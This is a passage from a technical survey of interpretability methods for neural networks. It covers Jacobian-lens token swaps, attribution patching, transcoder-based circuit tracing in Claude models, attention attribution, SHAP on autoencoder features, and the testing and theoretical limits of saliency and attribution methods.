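where $u_t$ is the token's row in the output matrix. The lens therefore works like a ready-made linear probe for every token in the vocabulary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes $v_t$ as the direction that raises the token's score fastest on average across contexts. Averaging matters because the rates from a single prompt would also reflect what that prompt happened to do with the activation. A high score for "spider" means that such an activation tends to make the model produce that word, now or later. The model may never do so on the prompt in question.

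### Swapping one word for another

When a researcher asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the model answered "Soccer". But Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that this is only a correlation, since the activation might reflect a choice made elsewhere in the network. The researchers therefore swapped the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" inside the model, and it answered "Rugby".

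To swap a source token $s$ for a target $t$, they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and work out how much of each the activation contains, $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two amounts:

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma(c)$ is $c$ with its entries in reverse order. An activation with 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything else in it stays the same.

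On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". On 50 prompts that also needed an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps of the intermediate words took effect earlier than swaps of the answers, by about 17% in the median case. If the vector for "ant" had worked only because it happened to contain part of the vector for "6", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

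Swaps succeeded less often when the same swap had to work for several kinds of question. If the model uses "France" as a general-purpose input, replacing it with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent together, and in that example it did. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap put the intended answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved words that were only weakly present in the activations before the swap.

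The researchers also used the lens to examine conventional probe directions. For 90 two-step prompts, they built a probe for the unstated word by subtracting average activations, then split each probe's direction into a part made of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the lens vectors for the unstated word at their original strength, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time. Most of a probe's direction may therefore have little to do with the answer.

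### What the lens misses

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's lists are mostly noise. The researchers can't tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the average table is too crude that far from the output. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, reports a similar pattern in Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" first appeared at layer 21 and topped the list in layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

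The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, which the reader has to put together, and a concept with no short name may not show up at all. The list of words doesn't show how they are related, so the binding problem applies here too.

A word on the list can also be irrelevant to the task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 received Spanish passages that never named the language. "Spanish" appeared on the list about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or simply continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers from Spanish to French and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It must have been using information about the language that the swap didn't change.

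### Linking a reading to the input and the output

A reading gives attribution a possible intermediate step between input and output. Scores for the words in the spider prompt might credit "webs" and "legs", but they couldn't show that "spider" came in between. A reading alone doesn't show what produced it, and the Jacobian lens paper says that what causes a concept to appear in its readings is still unknown.

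One way to find which words produced a reading is to treat the reading as the output. The score for "spider" at a middle layer depends on the prompt, so gradients or removal can estimate how much each word contributed to it. If replacing "spins webs" with "makes honey" lowered the score, "spins webs" would have helped to produce it. Whether the answer depended on the reading is a separate question, which requires an intervention such as the swap to "ant". A strong result on one question doesn't settle the other. For example, the Spanish passages led to the reading "Spanish" in every task, but changing that reading affected only some of the answers.

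## Tracing an output back through internal features

Swapping "spider" for "ant" tests an intermediate step that someone has already identified. To find such steps, researchers have to score every part of the computation between the prompt and the answer, then work out which parts influenced which others.

### Estimating many patches at once

Activation patching could in principle measure each unit's effect on the output, but every patch needs its own run. A model with 32 layers of 10,000 MLP units computes 3.2 million unit activations for a ten-token prompt, so patching them one by one would take 3.2 million runs. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda instead estimates each effect as the change in activation from the first prompt to the second, times the gradient on the first. One run on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Apart from the sign,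 the estimate is gradient times input with the second prompt's activations as the baseline.

The same method works for the connections between components, using the change in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* to find the parts of a network responsible for particular tasks, and it did better than the existing automated methods.

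Saturation can make the estimate badly wrong in attention as well as in ReLU units. If a head's matching scores for two tokens are 10 and 0, swapping them would move nearly all its attention to the second token, but the gradient predicts a shift of less than 0.1 percentage points. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two classes of failure that make important components look unimportant, and added a correction for each. They recommend using the estimates as a filter to choose which activations to patch properly.

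### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

Attribution patching ranks components without showing what they represent. Sparse autoencoder features are easier to label, but the effect of an early feature on a later one is hard to trace because it passes through MLPs with thousands of nonlinear units. A *transcoder* avoids this problem by approximating the MLP itself. It predicts the MLP's output from its input using a few active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024).

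The circuit-tracing method that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025 uses a *cross-layer* transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty, much as it does for an autoencoder.

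Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest Haiku transcoder had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that differs from the original this often can't reliably explain a particular answer, so the method adjusts it to fit each prompt.

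### Making the effects add up

The first adjustment fixes the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from the original run. The second adds an error term at each layer and token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines this term as the MLP's output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. The adjusted model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but this is weak evidence for the features, because the error terms guarantee a match however bad the features are.

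With these parts fixed, the effects of earlier features on a later feature add up until they reach the later feature's threshold. Each link's strength is the source's activation times a weight, as in the graph for "DAG". The weight is the sum of the contributions from every route between what the source writes and what the target reads, through the residual stream and the fixed attention. For example, suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4, an attention head copies its output to the last token with a weight of 0.25, and each unit that arrives raises the "Austin" logit by 2. The link then has a strength of 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2.

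Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the error terms. An *error node* can pass influence on, but nothing leads into it. Here is a made-up graph for a question whose answer is "Austin":

| Target | Incoming links |
|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 3 from the token "Dallas", 1 from an error node |
| "Say a capital" feature | 2 from the token "capital" |
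| "Austin" logit | 2 from "Texas", 1 from "say a capital", 1 directly from "Dallas" |

To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every link and scale each node's incoming links to add up to 1. They then multiply the links along each route and add the results for routes of every length, as Walker and Ewetz later did for chains of sentences. In the example, "Dallas" has an influence of 0.25 directly and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 through "Texas", for a total of 0.625. The token "capital" has an influence of 0.25, and the error node has 0.125.

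A real graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Pruning with the standard settings keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of links about 500-fold. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a feature that works against the answer can be kept as easily as one that supports it. Researchers then label the remaining features and group those that play similar roles. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling, which Ameisen and colleagues did largely by hand.

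### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. On a separate path, features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin", and both also have direct links to the "Austin" logit. Some links also run directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, bypassing the "Texas" features.

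These paths belong to the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them in Haiku itself by pushing groups of features to negative multiples of their original activations:

- Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely changed the "say a capital" features. The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but barely changed the "Texas" features.
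- Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then ran the same question about Oakland to find the features for California. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit this question less naturally.

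The swap is the most convincing of these tests. The intervention method makes it almost certain that the direct effect of one group of features on the next will match the graph, so the drop in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" is weak evidence for the graph. The graph's prediction about the final answer could much more easily have been wrong. However, pushing features below zero does more than remove them, so the size of the effect doesn't measure how much the original answer depended on "Texas" compared with the shortcut.

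*ADAG* notes that Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, using plain MLP units rather than a transcoder. In a joint report by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe both the step through Texas and the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model.

### Steps in unexpected places

Tracing can also lead to unexpected tokens. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

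Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku computes 36 + 59 using separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the size about right. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same pattern (6 plus 6) would suggest 92.

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an execution trace. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Other work suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs contain features for particular combinations of digits. The transcoder may have broken up a regular structure that the model uses as a whole.

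*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators that work by removing noise over many steps. The scope is even narrower there, since each graph explains one feature at one position and one step rather than a whole image.

### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. The estimate is subjective, but it suggests that the Dallas example is not typical.

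Ameisen and colleagues measured the match more systematically in the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and recorded how later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. They also made the same changes inside the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, which is a reason to trust long chains of features less than short ones.

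Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a library that anyone can use to repeat such tests on open models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b, which takes images as well as text.

### Explaining where attention goes

A graph that holds the attention weights fixed doesn't explain those weights. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original kind of graph links the first "Sally" to this output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs are essentially useless in such cases.

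In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. Before the softmax, an attention score depends on the vector $h_q$ at the token that is looking and the vector $h_k$ at the token it might look at. Writing both as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs:

$$h_q^\top W_{QK}\, h_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \big(u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

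Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the first token, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the second, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the bracket equals 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either feature is absent, the pair adds nothing. Credit therefore goes to the pair, as a link between "Bob" and "Rome" requires. Kamath and colleagues say they want to study entity binding next.

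To connect these scores to the answer, they also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in the graph. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they use sparse autoencoders at every layer so that each link spans a single layer. This makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear, and the scores may be valid only very close to the original activations.

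In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads used them to direct attention. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead.

The older graphs left out which attention heads carry the information, and a question about bananas shows this omission more clearly. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the trace leads back to broadly similar features on the word "banana", but one set of heads attends to that word when the colour fits and another does so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the calculation of attention changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign of the process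 most people would probably have guessed, in which the model first works out "yellow" and then compares it with the colour in the question.

The pairs explain a token's score, but the attention it receives also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token can receive attention because every other token has a low score, and the method doesn't yet find the important negative scores automatically.

### Error nodes and inactive features

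A trace has to stop when it reaches an error node, because nothing leads into one. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, Ameisen and colleagues couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder does worst on unusual text like this, where an explanation might matter most. In a multiple-choice case, Kamath and colleagues could show that "correct answer" features drew attention to the right option, but error nodes kept them from fully showing how the model had computed those features.

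The *replacement score* is one measure of the problem. It is the share of influence that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The made-up Austin graph has a score of 0.875. On a real prompt about telephone interviews, the 18-layer model's graph scored 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. Leaving out the error nodes would make these graphs tidier but hide how much of the answer they fail to explain.

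A graph can omit the decisive step even when its error nodes are small. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default for questions, and features for familiar people suppress them. The suppressed features don't appear in a graph for a question about Michael Jordan, because the graph includes only active features. Comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, revealed them. Such comparisons require someone to guess which features might have been active instead.

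Feature splitting is another problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active for all twelve. Each "during" feature seems to cover only some contexts, so a label such as "say 'during'" is too broad.

### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders are attractive mainly because they make graphs shorter, but this can hide interactions between features. For one analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. In another, "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain consisting only of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into the first layer. Much of that chain repeats one feature, so merging it makes the graph easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen"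 and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the risk in a network whose steps are known. The network has four inputs. Its first layer computes whether the first two differ and whether the last two differ, and its second layer uses those results to compute whether both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the outputs of both layers, so a trace through it would miss the intermediate step.

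The sparsity penalty encourages this through the same arithmetic as absorption. The penalty on a feature depends on the length of all the vectors it writes, concatenated into one. One early feature that writes a vector of length one to each of two layers adds √2 to the penalty, while two separate features that each write one of those vectors add 2. Using only the early feature therefore lowers the penalty whenever it can predict both outputs.

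Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps in this network, though in larger models they tend to leave more of the influence in error nodes. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders also gave different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B recited part of a software licence. The per-layer graph combined general features for lists of verbs with some memorization, while the cross-layer graph looked like memorization alone. Nobody can tell from this disagreement which graph was right, because the true steps in Gemma are unknown. For the Dallas question, at least, swapping in California tested the intermediate step directly.

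### Scoring autoencoder features with SHAP

Researchers can also score internal features without building a graph, by treating them as the inputs to an ordinary attribution method. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences from film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features and trained probes to predict from those features whether a sentence was positive or negative. They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method to score each feature's contribution to the probes' predictions. To check the scores, they changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the difference between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

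For a nonlinear probe with 116 features, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the methods reliably predicted whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right about the model. Part of the mismatch may arise because the scores explain the probe's prediction, while the interventions test GPT-2, which may not use the same features.

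A second test used 100 pairs of sentences for each of two kinds of edit. Xie and Al-Moubayed either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the one word that carried a sentence's sentiment. They then checked whether the scores identified the features whose activations had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. The deletions did affect GPT-2's output, moving the logit difference in the expected direction in 77% of pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

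The baseline may be another reason. With a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average over the training data. Suppose the weight is 1 and the average is 0.2, which is low because most features are usually off. If an insertion raises the activation from 0 to 3, the feature's score in the new sentence is 2.8. If a deletion lowers it from 3 to 0, the score is −0.2, the same as for a feature with the same weight and average that is off in both sentences. Using the original sentence as the baseline would give −3, but Xie and Al-Moubayed ruled that out because the scores would be proportional to the changes they were supposed to detect.

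## How attributions are tested and what they cannot show

Nobody knows how much each pixel truly contributes when a network labels a photograph "pomeranian", so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. They damage the network and look for a change in the heatmap, delete the inputs that a method ranks highest, or build images in which they know which part should get the credit. Each of these tests can reject a good method or accept a bad one.

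### Randomizing the weights

If a heatmap reflects what a network learned, it should change when random weights replace the trained ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on the Inception v3 image classifier in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights in 17 steps, from the output back towards the input, and computed new heatmaps after each step.

When layers of the network were randomized, the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so those methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps hardly changed, however many layers were randomized. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which gives sharp, convincing pictures.

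In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained smaller networks until they had memorized over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures similar to some attribution maps without using a network. In a network with one convolutional layer, for example, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out in the map even if the weights are random.

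Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results when the network's weights were randomized, because both multiply by the input. Suppose three pixels have brightnesses of 9, 5 and 1 and a gradient of 1 each, so gradient times input scores them 9, 5 and 1. If random weights change the gradients to −1, 1 and −1, the scores become −9, 5 and −1. The pixels keep the same order when ranked by absolute value, but the rank correlation between the signed scores is −0.5. In Inception's heatmaps, the outline of a bird likewise stayed visible after several steps of randomization, although the signed correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

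Whether Integrated Gradients passes the test therefore depends on whether the comparison takes the signs of the attributions into account. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 replication, also found that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

### Why a low similarity score can mislead

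In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that a heatmap should depend on the network's weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when the weights are randomized. The usual similarity measure depends on how two maps vary together, and random noise is uncorrelated with any other map. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of why they score so well.

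When the weights in a network's later layers are randomized, a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure because the earlier layers are intact. If those early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the later ones can't respond to it either. Many networks also have *skip connections*, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a good heatmap would not be expected to change much.

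Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, and every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other. If the weights are random and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total has at most about a 3% chance of matching it.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test can show whether the weights affect a method's heatmaps at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. Researchers still sometimes draw stronger conclusions from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity between heatmaps before and after randomization as a sign that its highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, although noise would have given low similarity too.

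### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

A more direct test removes the highest-scoring parts of the input and measures how far the output falls. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 photographs. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The two tests therefore give opposite results for guided backpropagation. One possible reason is that classifiers often rely on the most prominent edges in a photograph, so a picture of those edges is a good guess at what matters, whatever the network's weights.

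Deletion tests can mislead because the altered images are unlike any the network was trained on, and the output may fall for that reason alone. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Blurring removes texture but keeps colour, so it would hardly affect a classifier that recognizes lemons by their yellow.

Some tests for language models avoid abrupt deletions by keeping each word with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods with high scores overall, because they leave more words in the text. One such test measures *sufficiency*,

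$$\frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0},$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the model's output probabilities for the original text and for the reduced text, and $\Delta_0$ is the same distance for a blank text. A value of 1 means that the remaining words reproduce the original output. These were the results for film reviews on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Source of the scores | Words kept, on average | Sufficiency |
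|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chan's method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Removing one token at a time | 8 | 0.032 |

Random numbers beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, which also kept many words. Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average probability of keeping a word is the same:

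$$\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04 keep 1.2 of four words on average. To keep half the words, we take square roots ($\alpha = 1/2$), which gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and leaves the ranking of the words unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency in both language models tested, averaged over five datasets. But on the opposite test, which removes the high-scoring words and measures how much the output changes, random scores beat plain gradients and gradient times input in one of the two models.

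Huang and Chan's own method had the best average on this second test. But in one model, its lead came entirely from a dataset of yes-or-no questions, on which all methods scored between 1.5 and 2.4, compared with less than 1 on the other four datasets. Averaged over those four, plain attention scored 0.57 and their method 0.55.

### Retraining after deletion

Another way to handle unfamiliar images is to train a new network on them. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes such a test, Hooker and colleagues' ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes a percentage of the top-ranked pixels from the training images and trains new classifiers on what remains. If the ranking is good, accuracy should drop sharply as the percentage rises. It did for both mask-based methods tested in the 2020 paper.

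The new classifier is a different network, though, and it can learn to use information that the original did not use. Suppose every photograph of a boat also shows water, no other photograph does, and the original network uses only the boat. A correct attribution would highlight only the boats, and the test would remove them. The new classifier would learn to use the water instead, and its accuracy would stay at 100%. A wrong attribution that also highlighted the water would score much better on the test.

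The shape of the removed area can reveal the label. If the test removes exactly the pixels of a boat, a new classifier can learn to recognize the boat-shaped hole. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain, but like a probe, it doesn't show what the original network used.

### Images where the right place is known

Localization tests check whether an attribution credits the right part of an image. The simplest version compares the heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the labelled object. But a classifier may recognize a boat by the water around it, and an accurate heatmap would then fail the test because it highlights the water.

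To avoid this problem, researchers can design the task so that only one part of the image determines the label. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing both a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a good heatmap should highlight a different object for each network. Another version combined two ordinary photographs in one image, and the label depended on only one of them, such as a photograph of a cup of espresso.

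Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their heatmaps differed visibly from those for a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed the original randomization test, so the test's result depends on the task as well as the method. In an ordinary photograph with one central object, a trained network and a random one may both respond most strongly to that object, making their heatmaps similar.

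Planted cues can also test whether people draw the right conclusions from a heatmap. In the TCAV experiment with printed captions, people did little better than chance.

Even a perfect localization score shows only that an attribution method puts credit in the right place. It can't show whether the network used the espresso's colour or its shape, or whether the method assigned the right amount of credit. Good performance on a grid of photographs also doesn't guarantee good performance on ordinary photographs, where evidence overlaps and several parts may matter together.

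### How often methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the same study compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

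Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to five choices that users rarely see. Small examples from earlier sections show how each one can change the credit:

| Choice | What it determines | Two possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model computes when a feature is missing | Home ownership gets 0 or 2 in the lender's model |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | The first input to the product $x_1x_2$ gets ½ or 0 |
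| Path | The route from the baseline to the input | The smaller of two inputs gets all the credit for their minimum, or half |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count, and how much | LIME gives each of two necessary regions ½ or nearly 1 |
| Conservation rule | How the backward pass divides credit at each step | The information that attention copies gets half the relevance or all of it |

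In their view, there is usually no answer to which of two conflicting explanations is correct until someone specifies these choices. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices. Some disagreements have simpler causes that a checklist won't fix, such as too few random samples.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. This could help if it makes the model closer to linear, since the methods agree on linear models. But two methods that agree can still both mislead someone who wants to know how changing a feature would affect the output.

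### What complete and linear methods can't guarantee

Many people read attributions as predictions of how the output would change if a feature changed. If income has a positive score in a loan decision, they expect a higher income to help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions can be no more reliable than guesses. It cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

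The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is *linear* in this sense if, when a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, it gives each feature the same credit that the feature's own function would get alone.

Suppose a user wants to distinguish two ways the output might respond when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its actual value. For example, the output might rise with the feature or fall. The user sees only the attribution and can apply any decision rule to it, including one that involves tossing a coin. *Specificity* is the rule's chance of being right when the output rises, and *sensitivity* is its chance of being right when the output falls. Both refer to the worst case among all models that behave that way. The theorem is

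$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the attribution gives ½ for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee more.

The theorem assumes, first, that the feature can take values outside the range in question and that some of the baseline lies there. Second, it assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either way near the input and are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attribution gives the right answer.

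The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Take a single feature with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and ask what happens between 0.8 and 1.2. Completeness fixes the credit at $f(1) - f(0)$. In each model below, a straight line joins the output at 0 to the output at 0.8:

| Behaviour between 0.8 and 1.2 | $f(0)$ | $f(0.8)$ | $f(1)$ | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
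| Falling | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The feature gets the same credit in the first three models, although they respond differently near the input. It gets different credit in the first and last models, which respond identically there. By adjusting $f(0)$, we can combine any behaviour near the input with any credit. The same construction works with many features if the model depends on only one of them, because linearity gives that feature the credit it would get alone.

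The theorem is about what users can't infer from SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores, and both methods satisfy its two requirements. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The two methods' scores still correctly divide the difference from the baseline. For small enough changes, the plain gradient does detect whether the output responds to a feature, because it ignores the baseline.

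### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case theorem could depend on models that training never produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered a simple random model, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. At an input of 1, for a certain range of baselines, the sign of the credit disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

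They then tested trained networks on eight datasets, five of them tables on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three of them sets of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and chose 20 test examples. They checked whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and reran the network.

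SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh because each feature was a single randomly chosen pixel, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap. Attributions may still be able to identify an important region.

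Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model. For example, we can find out whether a higher income would help a loan applicant by changing the income on the application and running the model again.

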